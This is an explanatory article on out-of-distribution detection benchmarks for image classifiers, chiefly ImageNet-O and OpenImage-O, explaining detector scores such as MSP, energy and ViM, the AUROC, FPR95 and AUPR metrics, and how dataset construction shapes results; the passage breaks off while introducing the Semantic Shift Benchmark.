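# Out-of-distribution benchmarks such as ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, and what they show about safety in deployment

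## What does an out-of-distribution benchmark test, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A benchmark for image classifiers consists of photographs, some showing the kinds of thing the model was trained to recognise and some not, and a rule for scoring how well a detector tells the two apart. The usual motive for this testing is safety. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a driving system that should issue a warning and hand control to a person when it meets a scene or object absent from its training.

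Out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks are needed because a standard classifier always picks one of its training classes, even when none fits. A network trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, will assign one of those classes to a photograph of verdigris, the green crust that forms on old copper. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) collected images of this kind that a ResNet-50, a common image network, labelled wrongly with high confidence. Because the images were selected for this effect, they show that the failure occurs but not how often. They became ImageNet-O, which the paper describes as the first OOD test set built for ImageNet models.

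### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs like those a model was trained on. In the ImageNet benchmarks, a photograph is ID if it shows something from the 1,000 classes and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it doesn't.

New data can differ from the training data in two ways. In semantic shift, an image shows a class the model never learned. In covariate shift, a known class looks different, for example because of fog, blur or a different camera, but the correct label is unchanged. Covariate shift alters P(x), the distribution of images x, but not P(y|x), the distribution of labels y given an image, while semantic shift adds labels that had probability zero during training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, with a bicycle as an example of semantic shift for a model that has no bicycle class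 and nightfall as an example of covariate shift for a model trained on daytime images.

A classifier should usually respond to the two kinds of shift in opposite ways. It should still label a blurred dog as a dog, but it should reject an unknown object. In high-risk work such as medical image classification, however, Yang and colleagues note that developers may want a model to refuse anything that deviates from its training data, including a familiar organ imaged by an unfamiliar scanner. The ImageNet benchmarks mostly test semantic shift. A detector earns credit on them for rejecting new classes, and the standard version doesn't test how it handles blurred or badly lit images of known classes.

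Researchers also divide OOD data by difficulty into near-OOD images, which closely resemble the ID classes, and far-OOD images, which plainly do not. For ImageNet-1K, which includes triceratops but not Tyrannosaurus, an image of a Tyrannosaurus is near-OOD and a close-up of a woven texture is far-OOD. Dividing images by content is fairly easy with a small set of classes but harder with 1,000 varied ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a common benchmark suite, instead put the OOD sets on which detectors did worse in the near group. A "near" label in an ImageNet results table can therefore reflect how hard the images were for 2023 detectors as much as how similar they are to the training classes.

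### From a score to a decision

An OOD detector computes a score s(x) for each image and compares it with a threshold τ. If s(x) ≥ τ, it accepts the image and keeps the classifier's label; otherwise, it rejects the image as OOD. A developer can set the threshold with ID data alone by choosing a value that accepts most ID images. This is convenient because nobody can collect examples of every OOD image the detector might encounter.

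Most of the effort goes into choosing the score. The three scores below are post-hoc, meaning that they use an already trained classifier without retraining it. The classifier's logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, are the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities.

The baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its own top answer:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

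Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the probability a classifier assigns to its answer as the score, because classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on inputs they label correctly. Their handwritten-digit classifier still gave its answers an average probability of 91% on images of pure random noise. The probability was useless as an estimate of how likely an answer was to be right, but it worked tolerably as a ranking, with a real digit scoring higher than a noise image in about 90% of pairs.

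The energy score replaces the largest probability with the log-sum-exp of all the logits (here with its temperature parameter set to 1):

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

Its rationale is that training pushes this quantity up for familiar images, while softmax discards part of the information. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A three-class model with logits (10, 5, 0) and one with logits (5, 0, −5) produce identical probabilities, but their energy scores are about 10 and 5. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show the effect on a real pair. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had a confidence of 1.0 on one of its own test images and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. (The paper defines energy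 with a minus sign, so that low energy means familiar; the score here is the negative energy, and high means familiar.)

The Mahalanobis score bypasses the outputs and measures distance in feature space, the list of numbers h(x) that the network computes just before its logits:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, which rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. The score is high when an image lies close to the centre of some class. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used features instead of the final outputs because the outputs fit the training labels too tightly. An abnormal image can lie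 far from every class but also far from a decision boundary, where confidence is high.

All three are proxies, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that they are bad ones in principle. They say logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label to give, feature-based scores measure whether the internal representation is unusual, and neither is the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution. They trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score ranked the known classes above dogs only 53.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%, because nothing in the training had required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Three classes is an extreme case, but they also tested networks trained on all of ImageNet-1K. There they fitted a linear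 separator using both ID and OOD features, an advantage no real detector has, and it still could not fully separate the two groups on the harder OOD sets. The methods sometimes reach reasonable benchmark results, as Li and colleagues concede, but how good those results are depends on the metric.

### Three metrics and ten images

Suppose that a detector scores five ID and five OOD images, and that we sort them from most to least familiar:

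| Score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Five ID and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The top three ID images score higher than all five OOD images (15 pairs), the one at 0.80 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors but fairly far removed from the decisions a deployed system has to make.

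FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, uses a single threshold. With ID as the positive class, one lowers the threshold until it accepts at least 95% of the ID images. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that it also accepts. With five ID images, accepting four would reach only 80%, so the threshold must drop to 0.40 to accept all five. Three of the five OOD images (0.85, 0.60 and 0.45) score above 0.40, so FPR95 is 60%.

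In FPR95, a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts as normal, whereas in most safety engineering it is a false alarm. The metric fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% for every detector. On the 45,000 ID test images that OpenOOD v1.5 uses for ImageNet-1K, that means 2,250 normal photographs are rejected. A lower FPR95 means that the detector misses fewer OOD images at the same false-alarm rate. Whether that rate is acceptable in operation depends on how rare OOD inputs are.

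AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how rare the positive class is. Precision is the share of flagged images that are positive, and recall is the share of positive images that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. With OOD as the positive class, the ten images give an AUPR of about 85%. Copying every ID image ten times makes OOD images scarce, which leaves the AUROC at 84% but lowers the AUPR to about 54%. A random detector gets an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test set. ImageNet-O has about five ID images for each OOD image, so chance is 16.67% and an AUPR of 20% is slightly better than guessing, even though it looks low next to an AUROC.

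The same change to a detector can improve one of the three metrics and worsen another. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 over six OOD sets improved from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUPR fell by a tenth of a point. On one of the six sets, a collection of textures, FPR95 improved by more than six points while AUROC got three points worse. Leading with the metric that changed most isn't dishonest, but readers need the other two as well.

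### When the anomaly is the positive class

The FPR95 of 60% worked out above uses ID as the positive class. Road-scene detectors score every pixel of a street photograph, and their benchmarks often treat the pixels of an anomaly, such as an animal or lost cargo, as the positives instead. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) defines FPR95 as the share of non-anomalous pixels that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the anomalous ones. The miss rate is then fixed at 5%, and FPR95 measures the rate of false alarms.

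On the ten images, the reversed metric requires a threshold high enough to flag all five OOD images, including the one at 0.85. That threshold also rejects two of the five ID images, those at 0.80 and 0.40. The same scores therefore give an FPR95 of 40% under this convention and 60% under the other. Swapping the classes also raises AUPR from 85% to 88% in this example but leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

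The AUPR of random guessing depends on how common the positive class is, and in road scenes it can be very low. In the obstacle track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a road-anomaly benchmark by Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), obstacles are the positive class. They cover 0.12% of the image area and the rest of the scored road covers about 39%, so random guessing would score an AUPR of about 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues also make OOD the positive class in their ImageNet suite, so the reversal extends beyond driving. Two papers that use the same photographs can therefore report FPR95 figures that count different errors.

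### The recipe, and two choices that decide what it measures

An OOD benchmark consists of an ID test set, one or more OOD test sets, a fixed model and a score. The model is run on every image, the score is computed for each, and AUROC or FPR95 is reported separately for every OOD set. The model has to stay fixed because a stronger classifier can raise the result with no change to the detector. Its training data also have to exclude the OOD classes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for a model trained on the larger ImageNet collection from which the ImageNet-O images came. Tuning requires separate OOD images. Some earlier papers tuned their detectors on the test images, and OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside validation images from other categories to prevent this.

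Scores also depend heavily on where the OOD images come from. If they come from a different website or were shot differently, they differ from the ID photographs in style as well as content, and a detector can score well by detecting the style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple model detects covariate shift almost perfectly from low-level image statistics alone. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's prediction stayed the same, but the image fell by nearly 40% in the rankings of two newer detectors, ViM and ReAct. They suspect that even carefully selected sets such as OpenImage-O contain hidden differences of this kind. Taking the OOD images from the same collection as the ID images reduces this problem but creates another, because neighbouring categories in one collection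 tend to overlap.

Who checks the images matters because a category name is poor evidence of what a photograph contains. For example, "Aqualung" is not an ImageNet-1K class, but nearly every picture with that label shows a scuba diver, which is one. Software that compares labels will miss this overlap, and so will a person who does not have the 1,000 classes in mind. For ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours selecting 637 classes by eye and another six hours removing mislabelled pictures. If such an image stays in the benchmark, any detector that accepts it is marked wrong, even though accepting a scuba diver is the right decision.

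## How were ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O built, and what does each measure?

People checked every picture in ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O before including it, so neither set relies on category names alone. The people checking ImageNet-O saw only pictures that had already fooled a classifier, while those checking OpenImage-O went through a large collection of photographs without that filter. A detector can therefore do well on one set and badly on the other, as the usual baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), does.

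### Images chosen because they fool a classifier

Before ImageNet-O, researchers who tested ImageNet models borrowed their OOD images from elsewhere: random noise, artificial blobs, close-ups of textures, or Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, objects that many such images differ from ImageNet photographs in style as well as subject. Basart was one of the creators of ImageNet-O, and the group wanted pictures with an unfamiliar subject but a familiar style. They worked in four steps:

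1. They downloaded ImageNet-21K (Basart calls it ImageNet-22K), the collection of about 14 million images that contains ImageNet-1K.
2. They deleted the images of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes.
3. They ran a ResNet-50 on the rest and kept the images that it assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence.
4. They selected 2,000 clear pictures by hand.

Taking the pictures from one collection kept their style roughly constant. In the last step, a picture counted as "clear" if it showed a single, recognisable instance of its labelled class. Graduate students did this work over several months. They memorised several hundred class names so they would notice when a picture belonged to more than one class.

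The third step is adversarial filtering, which selects test examples based on a model's mistakes. Researchers had already used the technique to remove the easiest examples from language datasets. Basart and his co-authors went further and kept only the hardest examples, which the model got wrong. They reasoned that a model can pass an ordinary test by relying on simple cues, such as a green pasture behind a cow, and that filtering removes the images on which those cues work.

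Hendrycks and colleagues don't state the confidence cutoff for ImageNet-O or how many candidates passed it. They do give figures for a companion set, ImageNet-A, which contains photographs of known classes that a ResNet-50 mislabels. For the dragonfly class, they started with 81,413 photographs. A first filter left 8,925 and a second left 1,452. They chose 80 of those by hand, although they could have chosen hundreds more. The ImageNet-O filter applied a different rule to different images, so it may have kept a very different share. But the example gives some idea of how far a filtered set can be from a random sample.

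### The 200 classes and the first results

ImageNet-O comes with its own ID set, which covers 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, including triceratops, accordion, volcano and bagel. Images from these classes count as normal. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (Srivastava, Jain and Thigle, 2022) mistakenly describes the 200 classes as the categories of the 2,000 OOD images. The other 800 ImageNet-1K classes can be used to show a detector examples of anomalies during training, a method known as outlier exposure.

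The standard ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so 200 classes supply 10,000 ID images. With OOD as the positive class, positives make up 2,000 of the 12,000 images, hence the chance AUPR of 16.67%. The original test used MSP as the detector, on networks whose outputs cover the 200 classes:

| Network | AUPR on ImageNet-O (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2 |
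| *Random guessing* | *16.7* |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0 |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9 |
| DeiT-base | 24.8 |

ResNet-50 was bound to do badly because it was used to select the images. The result for DenseNet-121 is more informative because this network has a different design and was not used in the filtering. Its confidence still separated the two groups no better than chance. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the images transfer, meaning that images selected to fool one network also fool others. Larger and newer networks did better, but the highest score was 24.8%, far below the maximum of 100%. It came from DeiT-base, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of using convolutions).

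Changing the detector helped less than changing the network. On DenseNet-121, scoring images by the largest logit instead of the largest probability lowered the AUPR from 16.1% to 15.8%. A ResNet with an extra branch trained to estimate the network's confidence had an AUPR of 14.3%. Training a ResNet-50 to also recognise rotated images, which had helped with OOD detection elsewhere, left its AUPR at 16.2%. None of these methods measures distance in feature space, which turned out to matter.

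The group also left out models with a "background" class, which covers anything that isn't one of the named objects. ImageNet has no such class, and Basart acknowledges that a model trained with one might classify ImageNet-O images as background.

Later papers usually report AUROC and treat all 1,000 classes as ID. With 50,000 ID validation images, the chance level for AUPR would fall to 3.8%, so an AUPR from such a test isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

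### A broad sample, checked one image at a time

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenImage-O in *ViM* to fix two faults in the test sets then in use. The first was labelling by class, which allows photographs of scuba divers to be included under the name "Aqualung". Texture, a set of surface close-ups, has a "bubbly" category that overlaps with the ImageNet class "bubble". Places and SUN, two sets of scene photographs, were worse. Wang and colleagues say that a large portion of the images in them could not be told apart from in-distribution samples.

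The other fault was narrow coverage. If every OOD image shows a surface texture, a developer can raise the score by finding something that all textures share, without improving the detector on other kinds of images. Wang and colleagues call this "hackability".

OpenImage-O draws its images from the OpenImages test set, which contains 125,436 photographs from Flickr. These were collected without a list of class names or tags, so common things appear more often than rare ones. Because no one can keep 1,000 classes in mind, labellers compared each photograph with only the ten classes that an ImageNet-1K classifier ranked highest for it. They saw the name of each class alongside its ID images most similar to the photograph in the classifier's feature space. They then answered "yes", "no" or "difficult" to whether the photograph belonged to any of the ten.

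At least two people from different groups labelled each photograph, and it was included only if they agreed it was OOD. After a random inspection of the results, 17,632 images remained, about 14% of the original collection and nearly nine times the size of ImageNet-O.

To show that OpenImage-O was harder for detectors to exploit, Wang and colleagues ran nine detectors on one network and, for each dataset, subtracted the average AUROC from the best. They took a large gap as a sign that scores on a dataset are easy to improve. The gap was 5.61 points on OpenImage-O, 6.06 on iNaturalist (a set of species photographs), 10.52 on Texture and 14.39 on ImageNet-O.

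These figures are weak evidence about coverage. iNaturalist is restricted to living things, yet its gap is almost as small as OpenImage-O's. ImageNet-O covers a wide mix of subjects and has the largest gap of the four. The gap also depends on which nine detectors are averaged. Most of them use the classifier's logits or probabilities, and ImageNet-O is particularly hard for those, which lowers the average and widens the gap.

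A more direct check was to count how many OOD images fell closest to each ImageNet class. OpenImage-O's images were spread across more classes than those in the other three sets, but a set of 17,632 images would probably cover more classes than a set of 2,000 even if both were equally varied.

Separate evidence suggests that ImageNet-O scores depend considerably on tuning. Srivastava and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector that divides the logits by a constant and shifts each image's pixels slightly to raise the top probability. It reached an AUROC of 82.2% on a ResNet-152 with the best settings, but they picked those settings using the OOD images themselves, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to a fair test result. Wang and colleagues got 63.0% from ODIN without such tuning, but they used another network, so tuning may not account for the whole difference.

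### ViM and the residual

The paper that introduced OpenImage-O also introduced a detector, virtual-logit matching (ViM). ViM combines the energy score with the residual, which captures information largely missing from the classifier's outputs.

Like the Mahalanobis score, the residual uses the network's features, h(x). Across the training images, these features don't vary equally in every direction. They stay close to a flat region with fewer dimensions than the full feature space, in the way that the points on a tabletop all lie near one plane. Wang and colleagues find this region, the principal subspace P, by taking the directions along which the training features are largest. (Technically, these are the eigenvectors of $X^{\top}X$ with the largest eigenvalues, where each row of X holds the features of one training image, measured from an origin that removes the bias term from the logits.)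 They keep 1,000 directions for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for smaller ones. The residual is the length of whatever part of the feature vector lies outside P:

$$r(x) = \lVert h(x)^{P^{\perp}} \rVert$$

In the tabletop picture, the residual is an image's height above the table. A large residual means the network has produced a combination of features that it rarely or never produced in training.

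Such a combination can fail to show up in the logits. For example, a network might have three features, with class scores that depend only on the first two and a third feature that was always near zero in training. Pictures with features (5, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 4) then get identical logits, so MSP and the energy score cannot separate them, but their residuals differ (0 and 4).

The residual has the opposite weakness. It contains no information about classes, so an image that resembles no class in particular gets a low residual as long as its features stay near the subspace. ViM therefore treats "none of the above" as an extra class and uses the residual to compute a logit for it. This virtual logit is

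$$\ell_0(x) = \alpha\, r(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_k f_k(x_i)}{\sum_i r(x_i)}$$

where both sums run over a sample of training images, 200,000 in the paper. The constant α puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones. Without it, a network with large logits would drown out the residual. The ViM score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\ell_0(x)}}{e^{\ell_0(x)} + \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_{\text{energy}}(x) - \alpha r(x)}}$$

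The right-hand form follows from dividing top and bottom by $e^{\ell_0(x)}$, since the energy score is the logarithm of the sum over the real classes. ViM is high for unfamiliar images, and it falls steadily as the exponent rises. Ranking images by ViM is therefore the same as ranking them, in reverse, by

$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = s_{\text{energy}}(x) - \alpha\, r(x)$$

So ViM is the energy score minus a penalty for lying outside the principal subspace. Suppose training images have an average top logit of 10 and an average residual of 4, so α is 2.5. Two new pictures both have an energy score of 11, but one has a residual of 4 and the other 6. The penalty is α times the residual, so the first picture gets 11 − 10 = 1 and a ViM probability of 27%, while the second gets 11 − 15 = −4 and a probability of 98%. The energy score alone could not distinguish them.

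Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on BiT, a modified ResNet trained only on ImageNet-1K. ViM had the highest average AUROC over four OOD sets, 90.9%, with Mahalanobis second at 86.6%. Once the features were extracted, ViM took about 1.5 seconds to score OpenImage-O, while the team's implementation of Mahalanobis took more than half an hour.

ViM was weaker on iNaturalist, where it came third. The species photographs had the smallest average residual of the four sets, so the extra term contributed little. ViM also depends on the features the network has learned, and it cannot tell a new object from a familiar one in an unusual photograph, which is consistent with its poor handling of the zoomed-in ostrich.

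### One network, two rankings

The BiT results show how much the choice of test set matters. The table gives the AUROC of six of the nine detectors, in per cent:

| Detector | What it uses | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | probabilities | 84.2 | 57.1 | −27.0 |
| Largest logit | logits | 85.7 | 63.0 | −22.7 |
| Energy | logits | 84.8 | 63.6 | −21.2 |
| Mahalanobis | features and class labels | 83.1 | 80.4 | −2.7 |
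| Residual | features | 80.6 | 81.6 | +1.0 |
| ViM | features and logits | 91.5 | 83.9 | −7.7 |

MSP beats the residual by 3.6 points on OpenImage-O but loses to it by more than 24 on ImageNet-O. The three detectors missing from the table all compute their final score from logits or probabilities, and each also lost between 21 and 24 points. A developer with only OpenImage-O would rank the residual last of the nine detectors, but with only ImageNet-O would rank it second, behind ViM.

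The reversal on BiT appears in AUROC but not in FPR95. By FPR95, the residual is slightly better than MSP even on OpenImage-O, where it wrongly accepts 67.9% of the OOD images and MSP accepts 73.7%. On ImageNet-O, the residual beats MSP by both metrics. MSP has an FPR95 of 96.9% there, meaning that a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images accepts 96.9% of the OOD ones, which is slightly worse than accepting images at random.

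Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on five other networks. This table shows the AUROC of the residual minus that of MSP, in percentage points:

| Network | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| BiT | −3.6 | +24.5 |
| RepVGG | −2.6 | +13.5 |
| ResNet-50d | +3.1 | +25.0 |
| DeiT | +4.0 | +10.9 |
| Swin | +3.3 | +7.7 |
| ViT | +0.2 | +6.4 |

The residual trails on OpenImage-O but leads on ImageNet-O for only two of the six networks, BiT and RepVGG, and for RepVGG the order also flips in FPR95. It leads on both sets for the other four. For all six networks, the residual does better relative to the other score on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O, by between 4 and 28 points.

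### Why the filter handicaps confidence

To see how adversarial filtering affects MSP, suppose a classifier gives five ID photographs top probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, and ten OOD photographs 0.97, 0.92, 0.65, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The ID photograph has the higher score in 41 of the 50 ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC before filtering is 82%.

Now suppose someone builds a benchmark from the same OOD photographs but keeps only those with a probability above 0.90. Two are left, at 0.97 and 0.92. The ID photograph has the higher probability in 3 of the 10 remaining pairs, so the AUROC is 30%. The classifier and the detector are unchanged, but the selection rule has removed the images that MSP would have caught.

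How far another detector's AUROC falls depends on how closely its score follows the classifier's confidence. If the two were unrelated among OOD images, the filter would not change the detector's AUROC on average. The energy score and the largest logit are closely related to confidence, and their AUROC fell almost as much as MSP's. The residual does not use the class scores, and its AUROC did not fall.

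On BiT, the gap between the residual detector and MSP was wider on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O because MSP scored lower on ImageNet-O. The residual detector scored almost the same on both sets, and the average residual was 5.16 on ImageNet-O and 5.04 on OpenImage-O, a difference of about 2%. These measurements count against the alternative explanation that ImageNet-O images have unusually strange features, which would make them easier for the residual detector to catch.

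On Texture, which wasn't filtered by confidence, the residual beats MSP by 97.7% to 79.8%, and the average residual is 8.16. Feature-based detectors therefore have an advantage on some kinds of image, and filtering doesn't explain all of their success. It does explain most of the change between ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) accounted for the same effect in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*. They sorted OOD classes into groups by how confident a model was on them, and sorted them again when they switched from MSP to another detector. Keeping the groups that were hard for MSP might have given other detectors an unfair advantage. ImageNet-O makes no such adjustment, so every detector is tested on images selected using a ResNet-50's softmax confidence.

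BiT isn't a ResNet-50, so the argument applies to it only if different networks are overconfident on the same pictures. The results for DenseNet-121 suggest that they largely are. Galil and colleagues found an extreme case in the viceroy butterfly, which isn't an ImageNet-1K class but looks almost identical to one that is, the monarch. Each of the 525 ImageNet classifiers in their study labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs.

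The sharing is only partial, though, and the results for the six networks that Wang and colleagues tested are consistent with this. The handicap was largest on ResNet-50d, a close relative of the network that did the filtering, and on BiT, another modified ResNet. It was smallest on two transformers, ViT and Swin. Both had also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-O images, so their results don't separate the effect of design from the effect of having seen similar pictures. DeiT is a transformer without that extra training, and its gap of 10.9 points on ImageNet-O is smaller than those of the three convolutional networks.

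ImageNet-O measures how well a detector handles natural images on which different image classifiers tend to be confidently wrong. This is useful to a safety engineer because a system that relies on confidence will accept such images, and an average over ordinary images can hide these failures. With the same network, MSP had an AUROC of 57% on ImageNet-O and 84% on OpenImage-O, so the lower score doesn't mean that it is almost useless on unfamiliar images in general. The OpenImage-O score is closer to an average case for the kind of photographs people post on Flickr.

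### Limits of the two sets

ImageNet-O's main weakness is that its images were filtered with a single model, ResNet-50. Galil and colleagues call the set "strongly biased" for this reason. When they ran their 525 classifiers on it, ResNet-50 came last and many of the others did quite well. In the original results, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 scored slightly below ResNet-50, but those results used AUPR and 200 classes, which may explain the disagreement. A new network can score better on ImageNet-O than ResNet-50 by making different mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

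They address this by selecting hard images for each model separately. They took the ImageNet-21K classes that don't overlap with ImageNet-1K and measured a model's average confidence on 150 images from each. After sorting the classes by that average, they formed groups of 1,000 adjacent classes and picked eleven groups, from the easiest to the hardest. They then tested the model on another 50 images per class. Every model did worse as the level rose, and all were near chance at the hardest level.

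Most OOD classes appeared at every level of difficulty, depending on the model, and only a few, such as the viceroy, were among the hardest for nearly all models. If the same is true of individual images, ImageNet-O mixes images that are hard for almost any network with images that were hard only for one ResNet-50, and it doesn't label which are which. The remedy means that two models are no longer tested on the same data, but Galil and colleagues argue that comparisons are still valid because each model faces the same relative difficulty.

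OpenImage-O avoids the confidence filter, but its labelling still depended on a classifier. Labellers checked each photograph against only the ten classes the classifier ranked highest, not all 1,000. If a picture showed an ID object whose class ranked eleventh or lower, such as a small item in the background of a busy scene, nothing would have prompted the labeller to look for it. A second labeller offers little protection, because they would see the same ten classes and miss the object too. The picture would then enter the dataset as OOD.

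These errors are probably concentrated among images containing a known object that the classifier failed to recognise, where its confidence is often low. A confidence-based detector would reject many of these images and be scored as correct, even though the classifier had missed an object it was trained to recognise. The paper gives no figure for the size of this effect.

The agreement rule also excluded any photograph in which either labeller saw an ID class or answered "difficult". This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes borderline cases, such as an animal that might be one of the listed breeds or an object half hidden behind another. ImageNet-O has a similar gap, because its creators kept only single, recognisable objects. Cameras in deployment do capture such borderline pictures, and some of them will be OOD. A detector's AUROC is therefore probably somewhat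 higher on OpenImage-O than it would be on all the OOD photographs in the original Flickr collection.

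## Which other test sets make up the standard suites, and what does each add?

Papers usually report results on ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O alongside other OOD sets. Common ones are iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, which were grouped together in 2021, and the Semantic Shift Benchmark from the same year. OpenOOD combines several of these sets into a standard test. No detector ranks first on all of them, so the choice of sets partly determines which detector looks best.

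### Plants, scenes and textures

Most early work on OOD detection used tiny images and classifiers with few classes. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, show why those results may not carry over to ImageNet. They trained a network on random subsets of the ImageNet-1K classes and tested the baseline detector, MSP. Its FPR95 was 17% with 50 classes and 77% with all 1,000.

The standard suites include four OOD sets drawn from public collections. The iNaturalist set has 10,000 images from 110 plant classes absent from ImageNet-1K, sampled from a collection of 859,000 photographs of plants and animals. The SUN and Places sets show scenes, and each has 10,000 images from 50 categories, such as forest and iceberg in SUN. The Textures set uses all 5,640 close-ups of surface patterns in its source collection.

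Huang and Li checked categories by hand and then drew images from them at random. This is much faster than inspecting every photograph, but it can't catch a known object that appears in a forest scene.

iNaturalist tests whether a detector notices unfamiliar plants. SUN and Places mostly lack the central object of a typical ImageNet photograph, and Textures has no objects to speak of. SUN and Places largely repeat each other, though. They cover similar concepts, and each of the six detectors in the paper had AUROCs on the two sets that were within four points of each other. An average over the four sets therefore counts scenes twice.

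The paper also introduced a detector, the minimum others score (MOS), which requires retraining the classifier's last layer. It divides the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and adds an "others" class to each. The score depends on the lowest "others" probability across the groups. Suppose a model has one group for plants and one for marine animals. The detector would reject a truck with "others" probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95 because the lower value is still high, and accept a dolphin with 0.99 and 0.05 because the lower value is close to zero.

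MOS averaged 90.1% AUROC on the four sets, compared with 79.3% for MSP. MOS did best on iNaturalist (98.2%) and worst on Textures (81.2%), where a detector based on typical probability patterns beat it by almost six points.

### Species: images that larger models haven't seen

Many newer classifiers train on ImageNet-21K before they learn the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, so they have already seen the classes in ImageNet-O and other OOD sets drawn from ImageNet-21K. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2022) introduced the Species dataset to avoid this problem. It contains over 700,000 iNaturalist images of more than a thousand species that aren't in ImageNet-21K.

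The Species test set was designed to test a claim that vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21K had made OOD detection almost trivial. The evidence for that claim came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10. On Species, with ImageNet-21K as the ID data, a transformer using MSP averaged 53.7% AUROC and a convolutional network averaged 54.6%, both barely above the 50% expected by chance.

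The average doesn't show how much scores varied by kind of organism. MSP scored between 64% and 76% on fungi, plants, protozoa and microorganisms, but below 50% on all six animal groups. A score below 50% means the networks tended to be more confident about an unknown animal, such as a fish, than about a random image from their own classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute MSP's weakness to the number of similar classes. Suppose a photograph of a familiar dog gets a logit of 10 for each of three similar breeds and very low logits for everything else. Its top probability is about 33%. An unknown fish with one logit of 6 and very low logits elsewhere gets a top probability close to 100%. MSP therefore ranks the fish as more familiar than the dog, while the largest logit ranks them correctly. Using the largest logit raised the average AUROC on Species to between 62% and 63%, which is still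 poor.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

SUN and Textures images look different from ImageNet photographs in many ways besides their subject. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) wanted a test in which the main difference was the class, so in *Open-Set Recognition* they took their OOD images from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes, and removed the classes that are also in ImageNet-1K.

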